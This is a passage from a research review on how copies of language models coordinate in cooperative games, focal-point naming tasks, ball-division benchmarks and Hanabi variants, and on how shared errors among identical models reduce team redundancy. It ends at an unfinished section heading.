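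Results in other games were less consistent. The table shows text agents playing with their own copies, without and with the definition. In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. The score drops by 1,000 points for a collapse and by 1 point for each turn.

| Game | Model | Score without | Score with | Failures without | Failures with |
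|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi, two conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.80 | 7.78 | 21% | 3% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 7.88 | 7.20 | 20% | 13% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
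| | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

The definition lowered Grok's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. These counts include Ad-Hoc Conventions, even though the average score there fell by 40% or more. The agents could see the results of each of the ten rounds, but they revealed the lever every time and never formed a convention. Off-belief learning would have the same problem, as Hayler and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores what a partner's earlier signals meant.

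Grok's results in Brittle Bridge show the opposite problem with counting failures. With the definition, its failure rate doubled, but its average score improved by more than 130 points. A game counts as a failure if the score is −20 or below, whether the bridge collapsed or the players were just slow. Grok's average without the definition is low enough to imply several collapses, but its average with the definition is too high for even one, so all of those failures must have come from players waiting for each other.

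The definition can also remove a convention that already works. In the changed version of Tiny Hanabi, most code agents used alphabetical order to link action A to card 1 and action C to card 2. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 points without the definition, above the safe score of 8, but only 7.10 with it. When Gemini 3 Pro's programs played each other in Cat and Dog, the definition lowered their score from 10 to 5, while it raised the average for programs by different models from −0.51 to 4.46. A developer whose agents only play with their own copies could therefore lower their scores by adopting the definition.

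Hayler and colleagues think excessive caution is better than the large losses from mismatched conventions. They also searched for a better definition automatically. GPT-5.4 proposed revisions, and a program kept those that helped separately written Grok programs work together in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The result is about a third as long as the hand-written definition. Under it, agents should prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might plausibly make, and avoid those that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason.

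This definition improved Grok 4.1 Fast's scores as a text agent more than the hand-written one did, although the search had used only code agents. It also brought modest gains when different models' programs played together. Neither definition raised the text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi, even though mismatched conventions had caused most of the failures there.

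## Choosing the same thing and choosing different things

In the Cat and Dog game, two copies had to agree on what a signal meant. In a simpler test, two players who can't communicate each name a city. They win if they name the same one or, in another version, if they name different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave both versions to 16 language models and 301 people. Copies of one model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing.

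### Three instructions for the same question

The players had to name one example from each of 12 categories, including cities, colours, flowers, months, letters and positive numbers. One group of people could give any valid answer. A second group had to give the same answer as another randomly chosen participant, and a third had to give a different answer from another randomly chosen participant. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its earlier answers.

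Ballestero and colleagues measure similarity by the agreement rate, the probability that two independent agents give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model names Paris 60% of the time, Tokyo 30% and London 10%. Two copies both say Paris with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both say Tokyo with probability 0.09 and both say London with probability 0.01, so their agreement rate is 46%. In general, if one agent gives answer r with probability p_r and the other gives it with probability q_r, then

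agreement rate = Σ p_r q_r,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If a second model names Tokyo 80% of the time and Paris 20%, its agreement rate with the first is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 36%.

To estimate the rate from a sample, the researchers compute the fraction of pairs of answers that match. If 30 of the first model's 50 answers were Paris, 15 were Tokyo and 5 were London, the estimate would be (30 × 29 + 15 × 14 + 5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or about 45%.

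A pair's probability of winning the matching game equals its agreement rate, and its probability of winning the differing game is 1 minus that rate. If a model always says "Paris", two copies with the same prompt have an agreement rate of 100%, so they always win the matching game and always lose the differing game. Clever reasoning doesn't help them in the differing game, because if one copy works out that it should name an obscure city, the other works out the same thing and names the same city.

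For players who can choose at random, choosing different things is easier than choosing the same thing. Someone who picks one of the 12 months with equal probability will match any partner 1 time in 12 and differ the other 11.

### How much agreement was already there

| Pair | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
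| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies gave the same answer 58% of the time when they had no reason to match and 72% when matching was rewarded. People went from 14% to 31%. The incentive added 14 percentage points for copies and 17 for people, so the copies' lead at matching comes from how similar their answers were to begin with. However, copies had less room to improve, and they closed a third of their gap to 100%, while people closed a fifth of theirs.

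Copies also agreed more often than different models did, by 21 percentage points when any answer was acceptable and by 19 points when matching was rewarded. Having a copy as a partner therefore raised agreement about as much whether or not the players were trying to match. This similarity hurt when the players were trying to choose different answers, because copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 9% for different models.

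Ballestero and colleagues describe the three instructions as differing only in their incentives, but the prompts for matching and differing also included an instruction to think thoroughly before answering. Some of the change between the columns could therefore come from longer reasoning.

The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Copies of | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
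|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |

Gemma 3 27B had the highest matching score of all 16 models, even though it gave much the same answers whatever the goal. An evaluator who ran only the matching game would rank it as the best at coordinating. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 agreed with their copies less often when they tried to match them. The incentive to match raised agreement for the other 12 models.

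### From seven to one

The answers themselves are better evidence that models adjust to the goal rather than repeat a default answer. When the 16 models could give any positive number, their most common answer was 7 (37.2% of answers), and only 5.8% of answers were 1. When they had to match, 78.8% were 1. The letter "e", the most common in English, rose from 7.8% to 50.1% of letters. Among cities, Tokyo fell from 44.7% to 7.7%, while Paris rose from 39.2% to 53.3%.

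After these shifts, copies often matched on a different answer from the one they gave by default, so the 58% isn't simply a part of the 72%. Their similarity still helped, because they tended to move to the same new answer.

People adjusted too, but not always in the same direction as the models. When they were rewarded for matching, their most common number was 2 and their most common month was November, probably because they took part on 24 November. The models' most common month was January. Members of two groups can match easily within their own group and still fail to match members of the other.

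The models' written reasoning also suggests that they understood both games. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified this reasoning without being shown which instruction had produced it. When the goal was to match, the most common strategies were to choose what another player would find obvious or to look for an answer that stood out as unique. When the goal was to differ, the most common strategy was to look for something obscure. Strategic reasoning suited to the goal became 68 percentage points more common in both games, but the agreement rate rose by only 14 points in the matching game and fell by 31 in the differing game.

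Picking something obscure is a poor way to avoid giving the same answer as a copy, since both copies tend to find the same things obscure. When models had to name different letters from one another, 32.7% of their answers were "q", while no letter accounted for more than 7.3% of people's answers.

### Ways to make copies differ

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At the lowest setting, copies agreed significantly more often under all three instructions, which helped when they were trying to match and hurt when they were trying to differ. At the highest setting, they agreed less often under all three, but these changes could be due to chance. At both settings, models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing.

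Copies gave different answers more often when they were told to choose at random. Ballestero and colleagues had each model list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then pick one at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they were only told to differ. Choosing evenly from such lists would give a rate of about 2%, so the models still picked some answers more than others. When one copy chose from a list and the other was only told to differ, they agreed 4% of the time, as rarely as people did. The models could therefore produce varied answers, but they usually didn't randomise when only told to differ.

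Telling models that their partner was an identical copy, rather than another language model as in the original prompts, had little overall effect on matching or differing. Agreement rose by 1.7 points in the matching game and fell by 2 points in the differing game, and neither change was statistically significant. Models without step-by-step reasoning did improve significantly at differing. In the Cat and Dog game, the same information made models play worse. This is less of a risk in a naming game, because both players have the same task and can use the same rule.

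Giving each instance the age, occupation and other traits of a randomly chosen human participant made the results somewhat more like people's, but the models were still much worse than people at choosing different things.

### Where models and people look for a focal point

Aharon and colleagues studied matching using questions with short lists of options instead of open questions. They took 28 questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham and gave them to more than 20 models, with the options in several random orders. The main score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score 1 on average and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

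The table shows average scores when players could pick whatever they liked and when they had to match. The Llama column combines three versions of that model and the Qwen column combines two, so these are closely related models rather than exact copies.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick any | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| | Match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
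| Nottingham | Pick any | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| | Match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

As in the naming game, the models matched each other far more often than people did when neither was trying to, and trying helped people far more. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outscored them on the Nottingham questions. The Llama models scored higher than people on the same questions when compared only with each other, so part of their success depends on being paired with models from the same family.

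Models and people differed on individual questions. When people had to match each other's choice from five times of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two of the options. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while models tended to choose whichever place came first in the list, a rule that fails if the partner sees the list in a different order.

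Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, often wrote elaborate arguments and then took the first option anyway.

Prompts that suggested where to look for a focal point had mixed results. On the question about places, a prompt that recommended the option least like the others led models to choose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. Their score for matching rose to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. The score only measures agreement within a group, though, and a model that chose Ontario would still fail to match a person who chose Florida.

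A prompt that told the model it came from Nottingham and had a human partner from there worked better overall. Both model families then scored above people on the Nottingham questions. They nearly always answered the question about times with Saturday night, agreeing with each other and with people.

Position can also provide a focal point. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each decide which of them should own each disc on a 9×9 board. If they agree about a disc, its owner gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of that value. Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with those people had made in an earlier experiment. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player. It earned about 28.5 points on average, and its human partner earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned the same amount, but its human partner averaged only 18.8, a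 difference that the models' own scores don't show.

The evidence from a more realistic task is weaker. Models tried to predict where searchers had found 65 missing hikers, and the best of the prompts about salient places reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In 36 cases where the hiker was found near a feature such as a trail junction or a stream crossing, the average error fell by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. But GPT-5.5 had picked out these cases from maps that showed where the hiker was found, so rescuers couldn't know in advance when to use the prompt.

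### Eight balls and two identical agents

Naming different cities is a simple version of dividing work, where two agents have to take different parts of a job. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DivvyBench, a test in which the same agents sometimes have to divide targets and sometimes have to take them together. In one version, the targets are eight coloured balls, and at each step two agents each choose a ball at the same time, without communicating. Only one agent can take a competitive ball, so if both choose it, neither gets it. To take a cooperative ball, both agents must choose it in the same step. The team succeeds if it takes all eight balls within ten steps.

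Both agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and their prompts differed only in calling one the Leader and the other the Follower. The table shows how often teams succeeded with different instructions on how to reason, over 150 attempts per cell. The last column is for games with both kinds of target.

| Instruction | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
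| Choose the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The third instruction is Hayler and colleagues' coordination-friendly definition. It bans arbitrary conventions, which is a drawback here because agents need such a convention when several balls are equally good.

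Yuan and colleagues describe a "symmetry trap" in which identical agents collide on targets they should divide and split up over targets they should share. The collisions occurred under every instruction except Yuan and colleagues' own. Whether agents split up over shared targets depended on the instruction, since those that simply took the most useful action converged in 96.7% of games.

Two copies that choose with the same probabilities can't avoid collisions entirely. With eight balls left, they choose the same one at least 1 time in 8, and they do best by choosing evenly. Even then, the probability of finishing in four steps, the fewest possible, is only

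7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

But the team has ten steps, which leaves room for six collisions. Two players who chose evenly at random from the remaining balls would finish in time in about 98% of games, almost as often as with Theory of Scene, although they would waste about a quarter of their steps instead of 15%. So the copies failed to divide the balls because they strongly preferred the same ones, not simply because they were identical. Random choice is not a general solution, though, because it would almost never complete the cooperative games.

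### Two copies with the same prediction

When copies try to avoid collisions by predicting each other's choices, both predictions can be wrong because each agent makes the same prediction and responds to it in the same way. Suppose both agents would normally take the red ball. Each predicts that its partner will take red and chooses blue instead, so they collide on blue. Each then expects its partner to try blue again and switches to red, so they collide on red.

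The agents correctly predicted their partner's choice in only about 30% of steps in the competitive games, and seeing the partner's earlier moves didn't improve their accuracy. They were right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative games, but they could already converge in those games without making predictions.

Prediction still raised success in the competitive games from 40.7% to 72.7%. The agents need to choose different balls in these games, and random variation in their answers often separates them even when a prediction is wrong. In the cooperative games, where they need to choose the same ball, success fell by 10 percentage points. If several balls stand out equally, the same variation may lead each agent to a different prediction.

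If the trouble comes from copies mirroring each other, predictions should work better when the partner is a different model. When Gemma 4 26B replaced one of the two Qwen agents, teams that used prediction succeeded in 83.8% of all games, compared with 71.1% for two Qwens and 78.0% for two Gemmas. With a weaker partner, Qwen3.5-9B, the average was only 66.2%, so the partner probably has to be capable as well as different.

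### Dividing the work by role

Theory of Scene replaces the prediction with two questions about what both agents can see. The first is whether the roles and the situation already divide the work between the agents. The second is whether each target requires several agents at once, only one agent, or an earlier stage that isn't finished. The agent then works out a division for the whole team and does its own part.

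With competitive balls, for example, both agents could list the colours in alphabetical order, and the Leader could take the first and the Follower the second. With cooperative balls, both would take the first. Neither has to guess what the other is thinking, as long as both arrive at the same list and the same rule for who takes which colour.

The roles are essential for dividing targets. Yuan and colleagues kept the Theory of Scene instructions but gave both agents identical descriptions, with the temperature at zero. Success in the competitive games fell to 0.7%. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised it to 92.7%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. In the cooperative games, the teams succeeded every time with all three kinds of description. When the temperature was raised to 1, agents with identical descriptions still succeeded in only 11.3% of the competitive games,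 so their choices were evidently far from evenly random.

The question about targets matters most when the team has to switch between choosing different targets and choosing the same one. Without the question, success in the mixed games fell from 99.3% to 18.0%.

The instructions supply part of the convention, because they tell both agents to put the targets in a standard order. But they also worked when only one agent had them. Teams succeeded in more than 97% of games when the partner instead took the most useful action or used prediction, perhaps because an agent can adjust after a wasted step. Both agents in these teams still ran on the same Qwen model.

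Yuan and colleagues also tested two established tasks. In GovSim, five agents harvest a shared resource, such as fish, that regrows unless they take too much. The resource lasted for an average of 27% of the 12 rounds without the prediction instruction, 32% with it, and 85% with Theory of Scene. An agent that expects the others to overharvest has a reason to harvest first, which may explain why the prediction instruction helped so little.

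In Overcooked, teams made 2.41 dishes per game without prediction, 3.09 with it and 3.67 with Theory of Scene. So prediction helped in this game, where the cooks can see each other's progress and have different jobs.

### Why converging on a ball differs from naming a city

Copies agreed 72% of the time when they tried to name the same thing, but they sometimes couldn't converge on a ball, partly because DivvyBench sets a higher standard. The team needs eight matches in at most ten steps. If each step were independent, a pair that matched in 72% of steps would manage this in only 44% of games. Agents that predicted their partner had a match in about 92% of steps and still failed in 13.3% of games.

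The agents also relied on different cues in the two tasks. The naming game's prompt included no list, so models had to use what they had learned about cities or numbers, and copies have learned the same things. In DivvyBench, both agents saw the same list of targets and could take the first one.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by showing the two agents the same targets in different orders and telling them that the orders might differ. Success in the cooperative games fell from 96.7% to 0.7% for agents that took the most useful action, and from 86.7% to 0% for agents that predicted their partner's action. Success in the competitive games rose to 92% for both, because the different orders led the agents to choose different targets. The agents' earlier convergence had depended on seeing the targets in the same order.

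The agents could have used the names of the colours or places as a shared cue. With Theory of Scene, agents often sorted the names alphabetically when their lists differed, and they succeeded in 92% of the cooperative games and 80.7% of the mixed ones. The failures in the other teams don't contradict the success at naming, because copies can share knowledge of which answers stand out and still choose by position when given a list.

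### Ten guesses that must add up

Members of larger teams may have to make different contributions without knowing what the others are doing. Riedl (2025) studied this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a group guessing game like the one Ramesh and colleagues used. Each agent guesses a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group.

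Suppose ten identical agents each guess a whole number, and their guesses must add up to 203. If they all guess 20, the total is 200, which is too low. If they all then guess 21, the total is 210, which is too high. They can go back and forth forever without reaching 203, because ten equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of ten. To reach it, some agents have to raise their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

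In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 instances of GPT-4.1, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, as one would expect if randomness helps copies act differently.

Riedl then gave groups of ten one of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with its own name, occupation and personality. The third kept the personas and told the agents to think about what the others might do. To find out whether the agents worked as a group, he measured how well two agents' current guesses predict their next ones, and divided this information into four parts:

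total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, as when copies make the same guess. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, whether two agents change their guesses might depend on whether those guesses differ, which neither guess reveals by itself. The results were compared with shuffled versions of the data to rule out patterns that would appear without any coordination.

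All three kinds of group showed some synergy, but when agents were given only the rules, their guesses were poorly aligned with the shared goal. Personas gave the agents stable differences in behaviour. Only groups with both personas and the additional instruction combined these differences with contributions that complemented each other.

The third prompt combined personas with the instruction to think about the other agents, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor results of prediction in DivvyBench. The personas had already made the agents different, so they no longer had to make the same prediction and respond in the same way. A fourth group, with the instruction but no personas, would show whether thinking about the others helps agents with nothing to tell them apart.

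### How far to reason about a partner

Agents can also fail because one of them reasons too many steps beyond its partner. Suppose two agents have to use different doors, and both would normally take door A. An agent that doesn't think about its partner takes A. An agent that expects such a partner takes B. A third kind of agent expects its partner to reason like the second and take B, so it takes A. If the third agent meets the first, they collide at door A because the third wrongly expected the first to take B.

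*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that such mismatches in depth impair coordination between language models, because agents reason too little or too much about each other. It introduces an agent that uses earlier interactions to estimate how deeply its partner reasons, then predicts the partner's next action from that estimate. Tests in a repeated game, two navigation tasks and Overcooked support the approach.

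Copies with the same prompt probably reason to about the same depth, but that doesn't ensure they take different doors. If both expect the other to take A, both will take B. In this example, one agent has to reason exactly one step further than the other, so an agent that adapts its depth could succeed with a partner whose depth stays fixed. Two adaptive copies might both change depth at once and collide again. Adapting also requires earlier rounds to learn from, which strangers who meet for a single game don't have.

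## When every copy misreads the same teammate

In DivvyBench, two copies that tried to predict each other often collided because both made the same wrong prediction. A similar problem arises when several copies try to understand another teammate. If one copy misreads that teammate, a second copy may prevent the damage, but only if it doesn't misread them in the same way. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Will Beaumaster and Paul Schrater measured how often all the copies make the same mistake.

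### Hints with two meanings

The main test is a four-player version of Hanabi in which each player has a hidden convention for reading hints. Under convention A, a colour hint means "play the newest hinted card", and a rank hint means "keep these cards". Convention B reverses the two meanings. A player who gives a hint has to use the receiver's convention, so each player needs a belief about which convention each of the other three uses.

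Suppose Alice wants Dana to keep a green 5 until the green stack is ready for it. Alice believes Dana follows convention A, so she points out the card by its rank. But Dana follows convention B and plays the card immediately, so the team loses a life and the only green 5 in the deck.

A team can avoid such accidents by giving only hints that are safe under both conventions. This cautious team averages 11.1 to 13.2 points out of 25, while a team that knows every convention averages 18.3 to 20.0. Teams have from one to five lives and score 0 if they lose them all.

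The language models supply beliefs about the players' conventions, and a program uses those beliefs to choose the moves. Five models (GPT-5.4-mini and four Claude models) read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games. Given an explanation of both conventions, each model had to say which one each player was following, and it answered four times per game. A transcript contains evidence about a player's convention only if that player received a hint, and about a quarter of the players hadn't.

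Beaumaster and Schrater used these answers to form three kinds of team. In clone teams, each observer receives a separate answer from the same model. In mixed teams, each observer's answer comes from a different model. In public teams, every observer receives the same single answer, as if one copy had announced its conclusions and the others had accepted them. Even with separate answers, the observers in a clone team are unusually alike because they all read the same transcript, whereas players in ordinary Hanabi see different cards.

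### When shared errors hurt and when they help

Suppose Alice and Bob are each wrong about Dana's convention 20% of the time. The table shows how often each combination of right and wrong beliefs occurs, both when their errors are independent and when they always make the same error.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 80% |
| Exactly one wrong | 32% | 0% |
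| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |

If either of them can save Dana's green 5, the team loses the card only when both misread her. Making the same errors raises the probability of losing it from 4% to 20%. But suppose the team has one life left and both are about to give Dana a hint, so that a mistake by either ends the game. Making the same errors then lowers the probability of losing the game from 36% to 20%. Each belief is 80% accurate in all four cases, so the team can't tell from accuracy whether its shared errors are a problem.

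Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this. Let ε record which beliefs are wrong, and let B(ε) be the team's expected gain from acting on them. Let ε⊥ have the same error rate for each belief, but with independent errors. Then

- if a further wrong belief does more damage when others are already wrong, E[B(ε)] ≤ E[B(ε⊥)];
- if a further wrong belief does less damage when others are already wrong, E[B(ε)] ≥ E[B(ε⊥)].

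If the damage from errors compounds, sharing those errors can only hurt on average, and if the damage overlaps, sharing them can only help on average. The theorem requires the errors to be positively associated, which roughly means they tend to occur together. More exactly, any two quantities that never fall as more beliefs go wrong must have nonnegative covariance.

Both kinds of damage occur in Hanabi. To find out which matters more, Beaumaster and Schrater gave the team artificial beliefs of a fixed accuracy and varied only whether the observers shared their errors. When the team had two or more lives, sharing errors reduced its gain in all 16 comparisons, by 17% to 35% of the difference between the cautious team and the fully informed one. The team also lost 28% to 36% more irreplaceable cards, because nobody could correct a shared misreading.

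Sharing errors was expected to help in Hanabi games with one life, but the two effects cancelled out. The results therefore support only the half of the theorem about when sharing errors hurts.

### Three copies worth 1.11 observers

If n independent observers are each wrong with probability e, they are all wrong with probability eⁿ. Setting this equal to the actual probability that everyone on a team is wrong, and solving for n, gives the effective number of observers:

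n_eff = ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong).

This is the number of independent observers, equally accurate, who would all be wrong as rarely as the actual team. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 each misread 11.5% of the teammates who had received a hint, and three copies all misread the same teammate 9.0% of the time. So

n_eff = ln 0.090 / ln 0.115 ≈ 2.41 / 2.16 ≈ 1.11.

Three copies of Opus 5.5 therefore provide little more protection than one. Three independent observers with the same accuracy would all be wrong only 0.15% of the time. (Other definitions exist. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates an effective number from the average correlation between errors, so the two measures are not interchangeable.)

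The table covers the teammates who had received a hint.

| Team | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number of observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini clones | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 clones | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 clones | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 clones | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
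| Claude Opus 5.5 clones | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Mixed, four Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
| Mixed, three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini | 20.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.63 |

A single observer's error rate is 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Opus 5.5, a drop of about two thirds. The probability that all three observers are wrong drops by less than half, from 16% to 9%.

For example, suppose an older model always misreads 8 of 100 teammates and guesses about another 48, getting half of those wrong. Its error rate is 32%. Three copies all misread the same 8, and by chance they all misread an eighth of the other 48, so they fail together on 14. A newer model still always misreads the same 8 but guesses about only 6 of the other 48. Its error rate is 11%, but three copies still fail together on almost 9. Most of the errors that the newer model avoids are ones that another copy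 could have caught.

The models' answers fit this explanation. When one GPT-5.4-mini answer misread a teammate who had received a hint, the other three answers did too in 41% of cases, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. The table also implies that when one GPT-5.4-mini observer is wrong, at least one of the other two is right about half the time, compared with only about a fifth of the time for Opus 5.5. A clone team's average accuracy can therefore rise while its members get worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

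A higher effective number doesn't make a team better overall, though. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest number in the table, yet its clones are all wrong at once more often than any other team's. The number measures how much protection the extra observers add at a given accuracy, so an evaluator also needs the error rates.

When the models had no evidence about a teammate, copies tended to make the same default choice. Opus 5.5 chose A, the convention listed first in the prompt, in 89% of its answers about players who had received no hint. If half of those players follow B, most copies will be wrong about the same ones. Across players with and without hints, three Opus 5.5 copies were all wrong 16.2% of the time, only slightly better than GPT-5.4-mini's 17.8%.

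### Difficult teammates and a model's own blind spots

Observers that aren't copies of each other can still make the same mistakes, because some teammates may be hard for anyone to read, for example when their response to a hint is ambiguous. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated how much of the overlap in errors comes from this difficulty. They used an item-response model, a statistical model borrowed from educational testing, in which the probability of an error depends only on how hard the teammate is to read and how accurate the observer is.

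Across all teammates, three copies of Opus 5.5 were wrong together 18.6 times as often as independent observers would be. The item-response model predicts a factor of 11.2, so difficulty explains most of the overlap. The actual rate is 1.66 times the predicted rate, which suggests that copies of Opus 5.5 also share some errors that difficulty doesn't explain. This ratio is 1.37 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1.19 for Sonnet 4.5. For Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, difficulty and accuracy explain all of the overlap.

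The size of this extra factor depends on which models are compared. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used a similar statistical model to analyse answers to multiple-choice questions. When they included only OpenAI models, the models' errors seemed nearly unrelated, because the analysis treated any question that all of them missed as difficult. When they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models' shared errors became visible. Jo, Garg and Raghavan also show that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty can account for any amount of agreement.

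Four of Beaumaster and Schrater's five models are Claude models, so their analysis could count a mistake peculiar to Claude as difficulty. They got similar results when they left out one model at a time, but at least three of the four remaining models were always Claude models.

Mixing models should remove blind spots that only one of them has. If the observers' errors are independent for any given teammate, the rate at which everyone in a mixed team is wrong can't exceed the geometric mean of the rates for its members' clone teams. If those rates are 12%, 9% and 6% for three models, the limit is about 8.7%, so the mixed team could still do worse than copies of the best model.

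The four Claude models in the mixed team were all wrong about the same teammate 7.5% of the time, well below the team's limit of 10.3% and also below the 9.0% for the Opus 5.5 clones. This was despite the mixed team's observers being less accurate on average than Opus 5.5. The gap with the clones is small, about 11 of 750 teammates, but in the expected direction. Replacing one Claude model with GPT-5.4-mini reduced accuracy further and left the joint failure rate at 7.5%. All these observers read the same evidence, so a different model couldn't help much if the evidence was misleading.

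### What a shared misreading costs in play

Beaumaster and Schrater score the value of acting on beliefs on a scale where 0 is the cautious team's result and 1 is the fully informed team's. A negative score means the team would have done better to give only safe hints.

With five lives and independent errors, acting on the beliefs helps once they are more than about 62% accurate. With one life, they must be more than 84.5% accurate, because a single mistake can lose the whole score. If all observers share every error, the threshold for a team with five lives rises to about 73%. With five lives and 70% accuracy, the value of acting on the beliefs is +0.26 if errors are independent and −0.09 if they are shared.

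An evaluator who knew only that a model was 70% accurate couldn't tell whether to use it. Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this. If acting on entirely wrong beliefs hurts and acting on entirely right ones helps, no rule based on accuracy alone is correct for every set of errors, unless the harm from each wrong belief doesn't depend on which others are wrong.

The language models' errors hurt their teams in the same way. With five lives, every clone team did 0.15 to 0.19 worse (a little over one Hanabi point) than an equally accurate team with independent errors. The public teams lost more, 0.20 to 0.36. Both mixed teams lost 0.08, which could be due to chance.

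In five cases, an accuracy test would have approved a team that did worse than the cautious one. Two were clone teams (Sonnet 5.5 with two lives and GPT-5.4-mini with five), and three were public teams. The GPT-5.4-mini cases were marginal because the model's accuracy was close to the threshold. No such case occurred with Opus 5.5 clones, so higher accuracy is still useful even if it adds little redundancy.

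### A task where accuracy is too strict

In another task, a coordinator assigns work to twelve workers, each of whom follows one of ten hidden rules, which fall into several types. Workers without an assignment choose a task of their own type, which works reasonably well, so a coordinator can easily make things worse. A wrong assignment only wastes a round under the mildest penalty, but under the harshest, assigning a worker to the wrong type of task removes that worker for several rounds.

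When errors are independent, the coordinator needs to be 65.5% accurate at the mildest penalty and 77.9% at the harshest. Sonnet 5.5 identified only 49.6% of the rules correctly, which is below the required accuracy at every penalty level. Acting on its beliefs still achieved 32% of the possible gain at the mildest penalty and 22% at the harshest.

Most of Sonnet 5.5's mistakes did little harm. Only 1% of them confused rules of different types, and confusing two rules of the same type never triggered the penalty. An accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally. In the language model tests, relying on accuracy would have meant rejecting five deployments that helped, including Sonnet 5.5 at three penalty levels.

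Haiku 4.5, at 33.0% accuracy, also did better than its error rate suggests, partly because its mistakes were consistent. It gave workers who looked alike the same wrong label 1.82 times as often as it would have if its errors were independent, which added 0.14 to 0.21 to the value of its beliefs. But the theorem about shared errors concerns which workers a model gets wrong, and Haiku 4.5's errors were almost unrelated in that respect. The gain came from which wrong labels it chose. The task therefore shows that the consequences of an error matter, but not that shared misreadings help a team.

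### New labels and longer reasoning

The copies preferred convention A, so their joint errors may have come from the prompt. To test this, Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of A and B and collected 5,000 new answers. Most default choices followed the label, so models that had chosen A still chose it after its meaning changed. But on teammates who had received a hint, three copies were still equivalent to only 1.08 to 1.51 independent observers.

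In another condition, half of each team received the original labels and half received the swapped ones. This stopped the copies from sharing one default, but the teams still did worse in all 12 comparisons than they would have if their errors were independent. Only three of these differences were statistically significant. Different prompts can therefore reduce one source of shared errors without removing the rest.

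Longer reasoning helped even less. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much text per answer on 125 of the games. Its accuracy on teammates who had received a hint stayed at 86.9%, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers. The only clear change was that it defaulted to A less often, for 69% of the teammates without a hint instead of 89%. More reasoning can make a model less likely to guess the first option, but it can't supply evidence missing from the transcript.

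### The same pattern in people

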